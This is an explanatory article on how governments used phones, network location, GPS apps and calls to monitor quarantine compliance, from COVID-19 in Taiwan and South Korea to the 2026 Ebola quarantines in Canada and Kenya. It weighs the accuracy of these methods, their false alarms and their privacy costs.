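# Privacy and civil liberties when AI and location data are used to monitor quarantine and lockdown

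## Quarantine, lockdown and the ways compliance is checked

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments ordered billions of people to stay at home, and many governments used phones, wristbands and cameras to check whether people complied. Health authorities have separated the sick and the exposed from everyone else for centuries, using guards, home visits and, later, telephone calls to enforce the separation. By 2020, most adults in many countries carried a device that could reveal its location at any hour, and software could check thousands of these locations at once.

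*Quarantine* is an order to stay apart from other people after possible exposure to a disease, before anyone knows whether the person is infected. *Isolation* is the same separation for someone doctors know or presume is infected. A *lockdown* restricts the movement of a whole population or area, regardless of whether each person has been exposed. People blur these terms in ordinary speech, and some legislation does too. For example, a Government of Canada COVID-19 order defined quarantine as separating people in a way that prevents the possible spread of disease, which also covers isolation. The distinction matters when the state monitors people, because someone in isolation is a likely danger to others, while most people in quarantine never fall ill, and a lockdown restricts people about whom the authorities have no specific information.

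*Compliance monitoring* means checking whether people obey one of these orders. *Contact tracing* means finding the people an infected person has met, so that officials can warn, test or quarantine them. Singapore's TraceTogether, launched in March 2020, was a tracing app. As Human Rights Watch described it, phones kept an encrypted log of nearby phones detected over Bluetooth, and if a user tested positive and agreed to upload the log, the health ministry decrypted it into a list of phone numbers. The log did not record whether the user stayed at home. Turkey's app of April 2020, "Life fits inside the house", was for monitoring compliance, and the health minister made it mandatory for people with COVID-19. Under the announced design, users who left home would receive a text message and an automatic call telling them to go back, and the authorities would report those who persisted to the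 police, with a possible prison term of two months to a year. Human Rights Watch had not established how widely Turkey used the app.

The same data can be used for both contact tracing and quarantine enforcement. In March 2020, Armenia's parliament voted to make phone companies hand over all their customers' call and location records, which the authorities could use to find contacts or to monitor people already in isolation. China's Health Code app, which had some 700 million users, gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they had to quarantine. It also sent location data to the police.

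### The steps every system goes through

Compliance monitoring follows the same steps whether an app or a police officer does the checking. An authority draws up a list of people under orders, and a signal locates or identifies each person on it. A program or an official compares the signal with the place where the person has to stay, and a mismatch raises an alert. A person then investigates the alert, and a confirmed breach leads to a sanction. Finally, the authority either deletes the data or stores them.

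A hypothetical traveller, Ruta, flies home from a country with an outbreak to one that requires fourteen days of quarantine. At the airport she gives her phone number and the address of her sister's empty flat for the quarantine list. If a clerk types 41 instead of 14 in the address, every later check will target the wrong building, even if it works correctly. Being on the list also does not prove that someone was exposed. Human Rights Watch cited reports that Israel's security service, which used phone data to identify contacts, had sent a woman into quarantine after she waved from the street to a patient at home.

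Before she leaves the terminal, Ruta installs an app that sends her phone's position to the health ministry. The phone calculates its position using a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS. Her government could have used other methods. Taiwan's "electronic fence" relied on cell-site location, in which the mobile network estimates a phone's position from the base stations it connects to. Poland's app asked people for selfies for face verification, in which software compares a face with one stored photo to confirm a claimed identity. Face identification searches a list of many people for a match to one face. Privacy International's *Quarantine enforcement and Covid-19*, a running record of such measures, includes an announcement by the interior ministry of Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, that it would use face recognition to find people who broke quarantine.

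The app draws a geofence (a virtual boundary) around the flat and triggers an alert when a device appears to cross it. In Astana and Almaty, in Kazakhstan, the authorities set the boundary 30 metres from the designated place. A tight boundary can detect a trip to the corner shop, but it can also trigger false alerts when the phone miscalculates its position. On the sixth evening, Ruta is in the bath when her phone, lying beside a thick wall, calculates its position as 45 metres away, across the street, and the server logs an exit.

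This false alarm looks the same in the data as a real walk. An official phones her, but she does not hear the call. An hour later a police officer comes to the door, sees her in a bathrobe and closes the case. If she had been out, she might have been fined, moved to a supervised hotel or prosecuted. In the Turkish design the first warnings were automatic, so possibly nobody looked at a case until it reached the police. In that case, a person with a faulty phone would have had only a recorded voice to explain the fault to before then.

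On the fifteenth day Ruta deletes the app. The ministry still has two weeks of her positions, a call log and a record of one alert. If an official later consults these records for a burglary inquiry or a visa decision, that is *secondary use*, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

These steps work poorly for a lockdown. The order covers everyone, so there is no list to work from, and people may still shop or go to work, so there is no single permitted place. Officials may instead check whether people have permission to be out. Cyprus required essential workers to carry a form signed by their employer during its night curfew from 31 March 2020, and Moscow introduced digital permits for non-essential travel two weeks later. Alternatively, officials may study aggregate mobility data, which counts movement by area and time without names, instead of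 checking individuals.

### Calls, visits and supervised hotels

Canada's COVID-19 border quarantine strained the older methods of checking compliance. Officials gave travellers a leaflet at the border, e-mailed and phoned them afterwards, and referred those they could not reach, or who seemed not to comply, to local police (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2021). The agency had trouble finding enough callers, so it trained staff from the call centre that handled the pandemic income benefit and designated them as screening officers under the Quarantine Act (Government of Canada, 2020). A handout told travellers to expect automated calls and perhaps a visit from a screening officer or the police (Government of Canada, 2021). Those without a suitable place to stay spent the fourteen days in a designated quarantine facility. A 2021 summary by AMO, the association of Ontario's municipalities,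 lists more calls and door knocks among the new measures.

Each method has a weakness. A call to a mobile phone shows that someone answered, but not where they were. A visit proves that the person was there, but only at that moment, and it takes up an officer's time. A guarded hotel gives nearly continuous certainty but takes away the most freedom. Apps appealed to governments with tens of thousands of people under orders because they promised nearly as much certainty as a hotel for about the cost of a phone call.

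Methods that did not use electronics could be just as intrusive. Privacy International recorded that, in the same months of 2020, airport staff in India stamped travellers' hands with the length of their quarantine and Vietnam relied on a network of informants. The state government of Karnataka published the home addresses of people in quarantine, and Montenegro put their full names and home towns on a government website. A leaked location history would have to spread widely to do as much damage as publishing these details.

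### The rights at stake

An order to stay at home limits freedom of movement. When it confines a person to a room or a guarded building for weeks, it also affects the right to liberty, which is the right not to be detained without lawful grounds. Monitoring intrudes on privacy as well because, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, a location record also reveals a person's associations and activities. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, family, home or correspondence.

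None of these rights is absolute. Sekalala, Dagron and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Human Rights Impact of Increased Digital Public Health Surveillance*, set out the conditions in the Siracusa Principles, a non-binding text from 1984, under which a state may restrict civil and political rights for public health only as a last resort, under a law, for a compelling public interest, and where no less intrusive measure would work. Courts apply a similar test, called proportionality. Whether electronic monitoring meets the condition about less intrusive measures depends greatly on which alternative a government would really have used, because an app at home may well be less intrusive than a guarded hotel but is more intrusive than a phone call.

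Quarantine raises concerns about equal treatment because it has so often fallen on people whom officials already suspected. Sekalala and colleagues recall that in 1876 San Francisco falsely blamed Chinese Americans for the rapid spread of smallpox and issued quarantine orders on the basis of race. Legally required apps, including those that monitor quarantine, can also create inequality because they need a recent smartphone. Qatar's mandatory tracing app carried penalties of up to three years in prison in a country where 88 per cent of the population were migrants, many of them poor.

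### Ebola quarantines in 2026

Quarantine powers remained in use after COVID-19. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which has no licensed vaccine or specific treatment. The country had recorded 8,665 confirmed cases and 4,178 deaths by the week in October when Kenya found its first case, according to *Kenya*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

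Canada acted early, and from 30 May required travellers who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days to quarantine, though the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Media Update on Temporary Border Measures* (2026) rated the risk to people in Canada as low. The quarantine lasts 21 days, the longest that Ebola symptoms normally take to appear after infection. In July the government also barred most foreign nationals who had recently been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It extended the measures twice, to 27 November. That day, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures in response to Ebola* (2026) extended the suspension of visas and other immigration documents to 25 February 2027, but the notice does not mention the quarantine rule.

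Canadian officials check compliance with the Ebola rules almost entirely by telephone. Under the rules in the Government of Canada's *Ebola disease*, travellers must arrive with a plan for a place to stay, give an official the address and report within 48 hours that they have reached it. They take their temperature twice a day with a thermometer from a kit, write it on a paper record and read the results to an official who calls. In Manitoba, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Ebola Disease Interim Guidance* (2026), the federal agency sends a list of new arrivals every day, and provincial staff process it on weekdays. A regional health worker phones the traveller within 24 hours of the referral to ask about symptoms, the address and any difficulty in keeping to the rules. The federal agency calls once, between the eighth and ninth day. After the health worker's first call, a person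 who was never in an affected province needs no further contact, someone who was there without a known exposure gets a weekly call, and a high-risk contact gets a daily call. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Information Bulletin No. 5* (2026) describes a similar timetable, with first contact within one business day.

Neither the federal rules nor Manitoba's guidance provides for an app, a wristband or any check on the phone's location. All the steps of monitoring are present, but the signal is a voice and the comparison relies largely on the traveller's word. The penalty is a fine of up to a million dollars, three years in prison, or both. The privacy notice allows officials to use what travellers tell them for enforcement and to share it with police, other governments and contractors.

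Telephone checks are probably enough for several reasons. The numbers are small, with 1,486 travellers screened by 16 July, seven weeks in, according to the explanatory note in the Canada Gazette (2026). The rules also let people in quarantine go for a walk if they have no direct contact with others, so a geofence around the house would report every lawful walk as a breach. COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared, so a quarantined person in a supermarket could infect others while feeling well. People with Ebola generally do not pass it on until they fall ill, and then through bodily fluids. *Why Ebola outbreaks trigger extraordinary control measures*, an explainer from the vaccine alliance Gavi, gives the purpose of the 21 days as catching symptoms quickly and arranging tests and care. Temperature readings are more useful for that than location data.

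The dispute over whether Canada needed the rule at all also concerns the same biology. *Aid workers say Canada's Ebola quarantine hinders response* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that by 20 August Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had counted at least 11 Canadians who had cancelled assignments because of the quarantine, and 23 who had taken part in its Congolese Ebola response. Lily-Madeleine Seguin, a health adviser at Oxfam with 11 months' experience of an earlier outbreak there, did not go because three weeks of quarantine at home would have overlapped with a sabbatical. Mylene Ratelle, a public health professor, cut her stay short to finish quarantine before the autumn semester. Roojin Habibi, who studies global health law, called the restrictions "quite egregious" and said they rested on fear. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control advises returning travellers to watch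 for symptoms and to quarantine only after a high-risk exposure. Manitoba's own protocol might not have quarantined lower-risk travellers either, but the federal order overrides it.

In its July note, the government defends the measures as a precaution, arguing that a traveller can arrive feeling well and fall ill later, and that reporting in the affected region is poor, with an estimated 28 per cent of cases identified. A Health Canada spokesperson said that the measures aimed to make an imported case less likely and to find ill travellers early. But the note also reports that none of the 1,486 travellers had symptoms or a probable exposure. That does not prove the rule useless, since a rare event may not have happened yet. The order exempted some travellers from quarantine, such as aircrew and people coming to provide medical care, but others among the 1,486 had to quarantine on the basis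 of their travel history. Canada's health minister had said in May that it was "not a question of science" but of sparing people the trauma of past outbreaks.

Almost all of the burden on these travellers comes from the quarantine order rather than the monitoring. Seguin would have lost her deployment even if nobody had checked on her, provided she meant to obey the order. People in quarantine may not leave Canada until the 21 days are up, and they may not go out to vote in person, so anyone in quarantine during an election has to arrange a postal, advance or proxy vote.

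Kenya required contacts to spend 21 days in quarantine facilities rather than checking on them by phone. Its first patient flew in from the Democratic Republic of the Congo via Uganda on 3 October and died in a Nairobi hospital two days later. By 22 October, health workers had traced all the contacts, including relatives, passengers, aircrew, airport staff and medical personnel, and placed them in quarantine, the UN's news service reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Twenty went home on 26 October after a final health assessment and counselling, while 98 remained. The government expected to discharge 46 more on 3 November and was following nine contacts abroad through the countries concerned, allAfrica reported. The UN account describes no electronic tracking, and a staffed facility has little need of it because its walls keep people in.

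Eight of the contacts developed symptoms and tested positive, and staff immediately moved them to a treatment centre. By late October, Kenya had counted nine cases and two deaths, all linked to one another, with no sign of community spread. This is good evidence that tracing contacts and monitoring their health works. It is weaker evidence for holding them in facilities, because daily checks at home might have identified the same eight people as soon as they developed a fever, and nobody in Kenya tried that for comparison.

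## Locating a phone through the mobile network

A mobile network needs the approximate location of every switched-on phone to deliver calls. A phone constantly scans for nearby base stations and connects to the one with the best signal, and the operator's equipment logs the connection. Cell-site location relies on these connections, so it works with even the cheapest handset and the owner does not have to install anything. This made it attractive to governments that had to start checking thousands of people within days.

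### From one base station to several

The crudest method assumes the phone is at the base station serving it. Most stations split their surroundings into sectors, often three, so the operator also knows the phone's rough direction and can place it within an area. Ellingson (2025), in *A Method for Localization of Cellular Users from Call Detail Records*, developed a way to draw that area for court cases, where a call record usually shows only the station and the sector. In drive tests of 16 sectors near Winter Garden, Florida, 1.3 per cent of users were outside the areas drawn by this method, but in the worst sector the figure was 13.3 per cent. Larger areas would reduce these errors but locate the phone less precisely, and the same trade-off applies to the width of a geofence.

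The network can also use signal timing to estimate a phone's distance from the base station. Phones in a cell take turns to transmit, and a signal from a distant phone takes longer to arrive, so the base station instructs that phone to transmit slightly early, a correction called *timing advance*. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and the correction covers the journey both ways, so each microsecond of timing advance corresponds to 150 metres of distance. 4G networks adjust it in steps of about half a microsecond, or 78 metres.

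The network then knows how far away the phone is but not its exact direction, so the possible positions form an arc. Across a sector of 120 degrees, the arc is about 840 metres long for a phone 400 metres from a city mast, and more than 10 kilometres long for a phone 5 kilometres from a rural one. The distance itself is also uncertain. *The Vienna 4G/5G Drive-Test Dataset* (2026) compared 17,433 timing readings from 5G phones with distances based on its own estimates of the base stations' positions. The median gap was 69.6 metres, and one reading in twenty differed by more than 318.8 metres, though errors in the estimated station positions may explain some of the difference.

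To narrow the arc to a point, the network needs several base stations. In the 4G method known as *observed time difference of arrival*, the phone records when a signal from each station reaches it. If the signal from station A arrives one microsecond before the signal from station B, and both left at the same moment, the phone is 300 metres closer to A. All the points 300 metres closer to A than to B lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third station gives another curve, and the phone is where the two cross. Officials and journalists usually call this triangulation. It works only if the phone can receive signals from several stations and their clocks are synchronised (*Network Verified NTN Positioning for 6G*, 2026). If one clock is a microsecond out, the calculated difference in distance is wrong by 300 metres.

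### What makes the estimate wrong

The accuracy of a phone's location depends most on how far apart the base stations are. City stations stand close together and each covers a small area, while a rural station may serve phones several kilometres away and may be the only one within range. Taiwan's telecommunications regulator gave this explanation to the Control Yuan, the state watchdog, which published an investigation of the country's quarantine tracking in February 2022. The regulator also described two faults that can occur in a city. A phone midway between two stations may switch back and forth, so that it seems to move while lying on a table. A phone on a high floor has a clear line of sight over the rooftops and may connect to a distant station. At street level, buildings block the direct path and the phone receives a reflected signal that has travelled further. *5G Direct Position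 Estimation for Precise Localization in Dense Urban Area* (Li, Vicenzo and Xu, 2025) explains that this particularly affects streets between tall buildings.

In cities, the error in a phone's estimated position typically ranges from about 50 metres to several hundred. *Massive MIMO is a Reality* (2019) reports 50 to 200 metres for 2G networks, and *DeepSync* (2025) reports 100 to 500 metres for methods based on signal strength. Taiwan's regulator, relying on an equipment supplier, quoted an error below about 500 metres for the 4G time-difference method. In the countryside, an estimate based only on the serving cell can be wrong by kilometres.

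4G introduced signals designed for positioning, and 5G added wider channels and antennas that can measure the angle of a signal. Wider channels help because a receiver can separate the direct signal from a reflection only if the two arrive more than roughly one divided by the bandwidth apart. That is 50 nanoseconds, or 15 metres of travel, for a 20-megahertz 4G channel, and 3 metres for a 100-megahertz 5G channel. Studies that *DeepSync* cites reached errors under 10 metres with timing methods and under 3 metres with 5G positioning signals. Li and colleagues kept the error within 6 metres, but only in simulation.

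Ordinary networks locate phones much less precisely than this. Operators usually leave the optional signals off to save capacity for customers' data, according to the *COST INTERACT Whitepaper on Signal Processing for Communications, Localization, and Intergrated Sensing* (2024). A 5G phone is therefore easier to locate precisely only where the operator has switched these signals on.

### Why Taiwan chose the network

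Taiwan's "electronic fence" started on 5 February 2020, eight days after the cabinet decided to build it. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that it was believed to be the first system to enforce quarantine by tracking phones. To avoid disputes over personal data, the government first lent people new 4G phones. It bought 3,367, of which 2,400 were for people under quarantine orders and most of the rest for local officials. In its instruction sheet *居家檢疫－手機使用須知* (2020), Changhua County Government told borrowers to keep the phone charged and switched on, carry it with them and answer its text messages. Arrivals soon outnumbered the phones, and from 24 February officials also tracked people's own phones.

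The officials ruled out an app because approval could have taken a long time and correcting faults would have taken longer still, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the government's head of cyber security, Jyan Hong-wei. Quartz reported that the officials also considered wristbands but thought a phone-based fence less intrusive.

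Officials also defended the network on privacy grounds because it locates people less precisely than GPS. Taiwan's pandemic command centre put the error at 10 metres for GPS and about 50 metres for base stations, with more in the suburbs (Taipei Times, 2024). Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, also spoke of a 50-metre radius. However, *Mobile Health Apps That Help With COVID-19 Management* (Singh, Couch and Yap, 2020), a review that drew mainly on news articles, reported an accuracy of 300 metres, and the regulator's figure was 500 metres. With errors of 300 metres, a 50-metre boundary would have set off alerts constantly, so the 50-metre figure can at best describe dense city districts.

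The privacy argument is reasonable, since a location estimate that is off by 300 metres does not show which clinic or bar someone visited. It also does not show whether someone in quarantine walked to the corner shop. The privacy argument would be weaker if operators switched on precise 5G positioning.

In an early account, *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*, Lin, Braund and colleagues (2020) wrote that officials instead used GPS and cameras on personal or issued phones. They were probably describing the first weeks, when officials had instructions to help borrowers set up location on the lent phones and to check on them by video call.

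### From the airport to the front door

Travellers registered before boarding by scanning a QR code and entering their health, passport number, quarantine address and mobile number. According to Eigen and Wang in *Country Spotlight*, those without a Taiwanese number had to register again at the airport with a local one, and the government lent phones to people who needed them. The data then went to the official responsible for the traveller's village or neighbourhood. Some early forms contained wrong contact details, so the official checked that the traveller had reached the right address.

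The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sent each person's phone number, name and address in encrypted form to the five telecom companies, according to the health ministry's reply to the Control Yuan. Jyan told the Control Yuan that the companies learned only whether a number was theirs. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the ministry's is more plausible, since a company cannot set a boundary around a home without knowing where the home is.

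The companies' systems estimated each phone's position every ten minutes. If two estimates in a row fell outside the boundary, or the phone was off both times, the system sent an alert by text message. It repeated the alert every two hours if the phone stayed away or off, and ignored a phone that kept going in and out in between. Press reports spoke of a phone being off for about 15 minutes because the alert came between ten and almost twenty minutes after the phone was turned off, depending on how soon the next check came.

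Waiting for a second reading prevents a single bad estimate from sending the police to someone's home, but it also lets a quick errand go unnoticed. The system normally sent alerts only between 6 a.m. and midnight, so someone who went out at 1 a.m. and came home at 4 a.m. would apparently have triggered no alert at the time.

The alert went to the person under orders and to phones held by the local police, health station and civil affairs office. Police officers saw a name, phone number and address, according to Eigen and Wang, while city officials saw data for their own city and only the command centre saw data for the whole country. The ministry told the Control Yuan that health authorities could look up the previous 24 hours of locations for people in their area.

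One Sunday morning in March 2020, two police officers knocked on the door of Milo Hsieh, a student quarantined in Taiwan after returning from Belgium, because his phone was off. He told *Quartz* that its battery had been dead for about 15 minutes. Officials could not tell without a visit whether the battery had died or he had left. The knocking woke him, and when he turned the phone on he saw warning texts and four missed calls from different offices. Privacy International's *Taiwan operates comprehensive quarantine surveillance*, which summarises a BBC report of the case, says that it all took less than an hour and that one text threatened him with arrest if he had broken quarantine. Hsieh said he had not known that switching the phone off would prompt a response.

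By the end of August 2021 the system had covered about 666,000 phone numbers, and Chunghwa Telecom, one of the five companies, had sent 1,657,855 alert texts. Jyan claimed early on that only about 1 per cent of alerts were false. Local officials had reported 24,140 faulty alerts by mid-September 2021. About four in five gave a wrong location, and the rest wrongly showed a phone as off.

In July 2022, *COVID-19受管制對象足跡資料調取作業（電子圍籬 3.0）* (2022), the "Electronic Fence 3.0" rules of Taiwan's Central Epidemic Command Center, allowed local governments to request the call records of people they suspected of leaving isolation or quarantine. These records existed only if the person had made a call or exchanged a text message, and operators could supply them only after 48 hours. The rules state that a phone connects to the station with the strongest signal, which is not necessarily the nearest, so the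 records are not direct evidence that someone left, and that any penalty should rest on other firm evidence.

### Electronic Fence 2.0 searches event sites

The original electronic fence checked whether a person's phone was still near one address. At New Year 2021 the government used Electronic Fence 2.0, which checked whether anyone on a list had come near a particular place. The people on the list were under "self-health management", a looser regime that applied, for instance, to those who had just finished quarantine. They could go out, but on 22 December 2020 the command centre banned them from large events.

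Officials selected the base stations around an event. When a listed phone registered with one of them, the system texted its owner and notified police and health staff. The ministry said it did not locate these people outside those areas. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Taipei asked for alerts within 650 metres of its events on New Year's Eve, and that city staff phoned anyone still there ten minutes after the text. The system detected about 30 people, who left within 20 minutes of the text or call. At a concert by the rock band Mayday in Taoyuan, police removed five people with the help of identity checks, and the mayor said the city would fine them.

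A circle with a radius of 650 metres covers 1.3 square kilometres, which in a city includes homes, hotels and shops. A match therefore placed a phone near the event but did not show that its owner was attending. The CDC's deputy head said the system targeted only people on the list. That limit was set by policy rather than by the technology, because base stations register every phone in range. The ministry first named the system Skynet, but changed the name after people pointed out that China's surveillance network had the same one, according to another article in the Taipei Times (2021).

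The command centre stopped Electronic Fence 2.0 on 1 March 2021, after two months. It told the Control Yuan that the search areas included places unrelated to the events, that the resulting alerts made more work for police and health staff, and that the system did nothing about nightclubs, karaoke parlours or shopping centres, where the risk could be greater. The ministry admitted that it had rushed to get the fence running without first assessing the impact.

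### The phone that stays at home

All these methods locate a phone, so someone who goes out without it appears to be obeying the order. The phones that Taiwan lent out in the first weeks were especially easy to leave behind, because many borrowers presumably had a phone of their own to take with them. To check that people were at home, health staff called contacts of confirmed cases twice a day, and village officials called arriving travellers once or twice a day. Chang notes in *Behind Normalcy*, an article for the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, that people had to answer calls or texts during the day to show that the phone was not unattended. A person who went out between calls, or left the phone with a relative who replied to the texts, could still escape notice.

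The police therefore also checked people in person. M-Police, a system dating from 2007, lets officers search police databases from a mobile device, and in 2020 the government added the list of people under quarantine orders. Officers checked the identities of customers in bars and karaoke parlours against the list. By the end of March 2020 they had caught more than a dozen people this way, according to *Quartz*, and Eigen and Wang mention one whom officers found at a nightclub.

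These checks do not depend on a phone signal, so a flat battery or a distant base station cannot cause errors. But they work only where officers happen to go, and someone who broke quarantine to visit a friend's flat was unlikely to meet one. They also extend monitoring to people who are not under any order, since officers have to check everyone in a bar to find the one customer who should be at home.

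## Satellite-positioning apps and electronic wristbands

Outdoors, a phone's satellite receiver can usually locate it to within several metres, much more precisely than a mobile network can. But satellite positioning works worst indoors, where people in quarantine are. Like Taiwan's electronic fence, a positioning app tracks the phone and not its owner, so several governments added a wristband to keep the two together.

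### How a phone computes its position

GNSS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the ground and constantly broadcast the time and their own positions. A phone records when each signal arrives, and the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to that satellite. That distance places the phone somewhere on a sphere around the satellite, and three such spheres meet at only one point near the ground.

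The phone's clock complicates the sum, because it is far less accurate than the atomic clocks on the satellites. Any error in it puts every distance out by the same amount:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The phone has to work out its clock error as well as its latitude, longitude and height. Each satellite signal provides one equation, so the phone needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for these four unknowns.

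Those signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and a concrete ceiling can block them. A phone near a window may receive only the satellites in one strip of sky. Their spheres then cross at a shallow angle, so a small error in a distance becomes a large error in the position. Reflections also cause errors, as they do for signals from base stations. If a signal bounces off the building opposite and travels an extra 80 metres, the computed distance is 80 metres too long. *The Implications of Using Digital Technologies in the Management of COVID-19*, a comparison of Japan and South Korea, attributes the poor performance of GPS indoors to both faults.

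Wi-Fi can fill the gap. A router usually reaches only some tens of metres, so a phone that receives its signal must be close by. In the common form of Wi-Fi positioning, the phone lists the routers around it and looks them up in a database of known router locations. In a simpler form that needs no database, the app stores the networks the phone receives at home and treats the phone as being there while it still receives them.

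### The geofence rule and the false exit

In the simplest kind of geofence, the app stores the coordinates of the home, computes the distance from there to each new position (a "fix"), and raises an alert if that distance is greater than the radius of the fence, r.

Suppose that a person stays exactly at the centre of the fence, and that the errors of each fix in the north–south and east–west directions are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a spread (standard deviation) of s. The probability that a fix falls outside the fence is then

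P = exp(−r²/2s²)

The formula for P comes from adding up the chances that a fix lands in each thin ring at distance r or more from the true position. For a ring at distance ρ, that chance is (ρ/s²) × exp(−ρ²/2s²) times the ring's width.

An app that takes a fix every ten minutes takes 144 a day, so the expected number of false exits a day is 144 × P:

| Fence radius r | Spread s | Chance per fix | False exits per day |
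|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 30 m | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 100 m | 50 m | 13.5% | 19 |
| 100 m | 80 m | 46% | 66 |
| 200 m | 50 m | 0.03% | 0.05 |

A modest loss of accuracy, with the spread increasing from 30 to 50 metres, multiplies false exits by 35. Only the ratio of r to s matters, so the 30-metre boundary in Kazakhstan would need a spread of 9 metres to do as well as a 100-metre fence with a spread of 30. Doubling the radius to 200 metres nearly eliminates false exits, but the fence then encloses almost 13 hectares. Very large errors are more common in practice than the bell curve predicts, so the lowest figures in the table are probably too low.

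The obvious way to reduce false alerts is to wait for several bad location fixes in a row, as Taiwan did. With r = 100 and s = 50, if the errors were independent, requiring two bad fixes in a row would cut false alerts from 19 a day to between two and three, and requiring three would cut them to about one every three days.

But indoor errors tend to last, because a phone on a bedside table receives the same reflections ten minutes later, when the satellites have moved only a little. If each error lasted a full hour, the day would contain 24 independent errors instead of 144. About three of them would put the phone outside the fence for six consecutive fixes each, and so pass the three-in-a-row test. To filter them out, the app would have to wait more than an hour, which is long enough for a trip to the supermarket.

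### South Korea's quarantine app

South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety released its Self-Quarantine Safety Protection app for Android phones on 7 March 2020, when about 32,400 people were in quarantine, and an iPhone version later that month. Each person in quarantine already had a local government case officer who phoned twice a day. Users also reported symptoms such as fever and cough through the app twice a day. Lee's *Self-Quarantine App Launches Today... Police to 'Quickly Track' if Location is Left* reports that an alarm sounded on both the user's phone and the officer's if the phone left the designated place or the user switched GPS off. Once the officer confirmed a departure, the police could trace the person and take them back by force if they refused to return.

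The ministry had ruled out cell-site location and Wi-Fi positioning, citing low accuracy and the need to set up each home individually. Jung Chang-hyun, the official who supervised the app's development, told MIT Technology Review (*South Korea is watching quarantined citizens with a smartphone app*, 2020) that the design allowed for GPS errors, but would not disclose the fence's radius.

The app was optional at first, and by 20 March 4,787 of 10,594 people in quarantine, or 45 per cent, had installed it. In the week to 19 March the ministry received reports of three or four departures a day among app users, including one person who went out for cigarettes and another for household goods. Officers persuaded them to go home. The ministry told Jo that the alarm also put psychological pressure on people to stay in (*Unauthorized Daily Departures 3-4 Times While Using 'Self-Quarantine App'*),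 but a week of reports without a comparison group could not show that.

From April, people arriving from abroad had to install the app, according to *Major Security Flaws Found in South Korea Quarantine App*. On 26 August, 5,216 of the 63,975 people in quarantine, or 8.2 per cent, still did not have it. The share with the app ranged from 74.5 per cent on Jeju island to 100 per cent in South Chungcheong province. Kim Suwan, who reported these figures for the newspaper Asia Economy, wrote that officials could not compel anyone who refused. The OECD's *Korea's 'Self Quarantine Safety Protection App'* also describes the tracking as consensual. Health centres phoned those without the app and made surprise visits. The Seoul district of Yeongdeungpo assigned about 70 per cent of its 1,500 employees to quarantine duty. Kang Ki-yoon, the opposition legislator who obtained the figures, complained that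 local governments were not making the calls properly and that a call was a poor way to confirm where someone was.

#### False alarms on both phones

By then the people who did have the app were complaining about it. In *Although They Haven't Left, the 'Beep Beep' Sound Goes Off Constantly*, a 26-year-old who had not left home told Jeong and Lee that alarms rang day and night, and that health centre staff and police came to the door after one missed call. One officer wrote in a review of the officials' version of the app that a person in quarantine had sworn at length after the app wrongly reported that they had left. People who left without permission faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won (about 8,000 US dollars).

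Six months later, little had changed. An official in South Chungcheong, the province where everyone had installed the app, told Jeong and Lee in March 2021 that false location alerts rang "dozens or hundreds of times a day" and got in the way of other work. Many people in the area were foreign workers, so even explaining the fault to them over the phone was hard. Some users also reported dozens of alarms a day.

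These numbers are in line with the formula. Jeong and Lee put the average error of GPS at about 100 metres, and at several hundred among high-rise buildings. An average of 100 metres is poor for a phone outdoors but plausible for one in a flat. It corresponds to a spread of about 80 metres, which would produce 66 false exits a day for one person with a 100-metre fence and a fix every ten minutes. The real radius and interval are unknown, so this is only a check on plausibility. Ryu, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Quarantine Noncompliance During the COVID-19 Pandemic in South Korea*, found a median of only 1.6 recorded violations a day per 10,000 people in quarantine, so nearly all such alerts must have been false.

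The ministry blamed the haste of March 2020 and the use of a positioning system meant for the outdoors. It also said the app sometimes received a wrong position derived from base stations, which phones commonly use when they receive too few satellite signals.

Its main fix was the Wi-Fi method it had at first rejected. The app stored the Wi-Fi signal of the quarantine address and suppressed the exit alert while the phone could detect it. This removes many false alarms but can miss a short walk to a neighbour's flat, where the phone may still pick up the same router. The method worked only on Android, probably because Apple does not let ordinary iPhone apps scan nearby networks, and the ministry thought that iPhone users therefore had more errors. Two people who behaved identically could face different risks of a police visit because they had different phones. For iPhones, the ministry was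 trying to combine GPS with the phone's motion sensors, and in March 2021 it was still promising a new version for later that year.

*The Implications of Using Digital Technologies in the Management of COVID-19* describes technical difficulties in South Korea's pandemic apps as few and short. That does not fit the quarantine app, because users and officials were reporting the same fault a year after its release, but it may be fair for the vaccination and check-in apps the paper also covers.

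In late April 2020 the ministry added motion detection to catch people who went out and left their phones behind. If the phone lay still for a certain time, a notification appeared, and if the user did not respond, the officer called. This feature also caused false alarms, because a phone can lie still while its owner reads or sleeps. One woman told Jeong and Lee that the messages kept coming and that she had to keep watching her phone.

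#### A security hole

In May 2020 Frédéric Rechtenstein, a security researcher living in Seoul, returned from a trip abroad and examined South Korea's self-isolation app during his quarantine. He found that the app did not generate user IDs at random, so an outsider could guess them and reach other people's private information. The developers had also written the encryption key, 1234567890123456, into the app's code. Engadget's *South Korea's self-isolation app had a serious security flaw*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that an attacker could have made someone appear to be leaving home. More than 162,000 people had downloaded the app by June.

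That possibility is more serious than an ordinary leak, because an exit record could lead to a prosecution. Jung apologised and blamed the speed of the launch. The developer, Winitech, said its staff lacked security training and that the government's requests for more surveillance features had slowed its search for bugs. An update fixed the flaws, and officials said they had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

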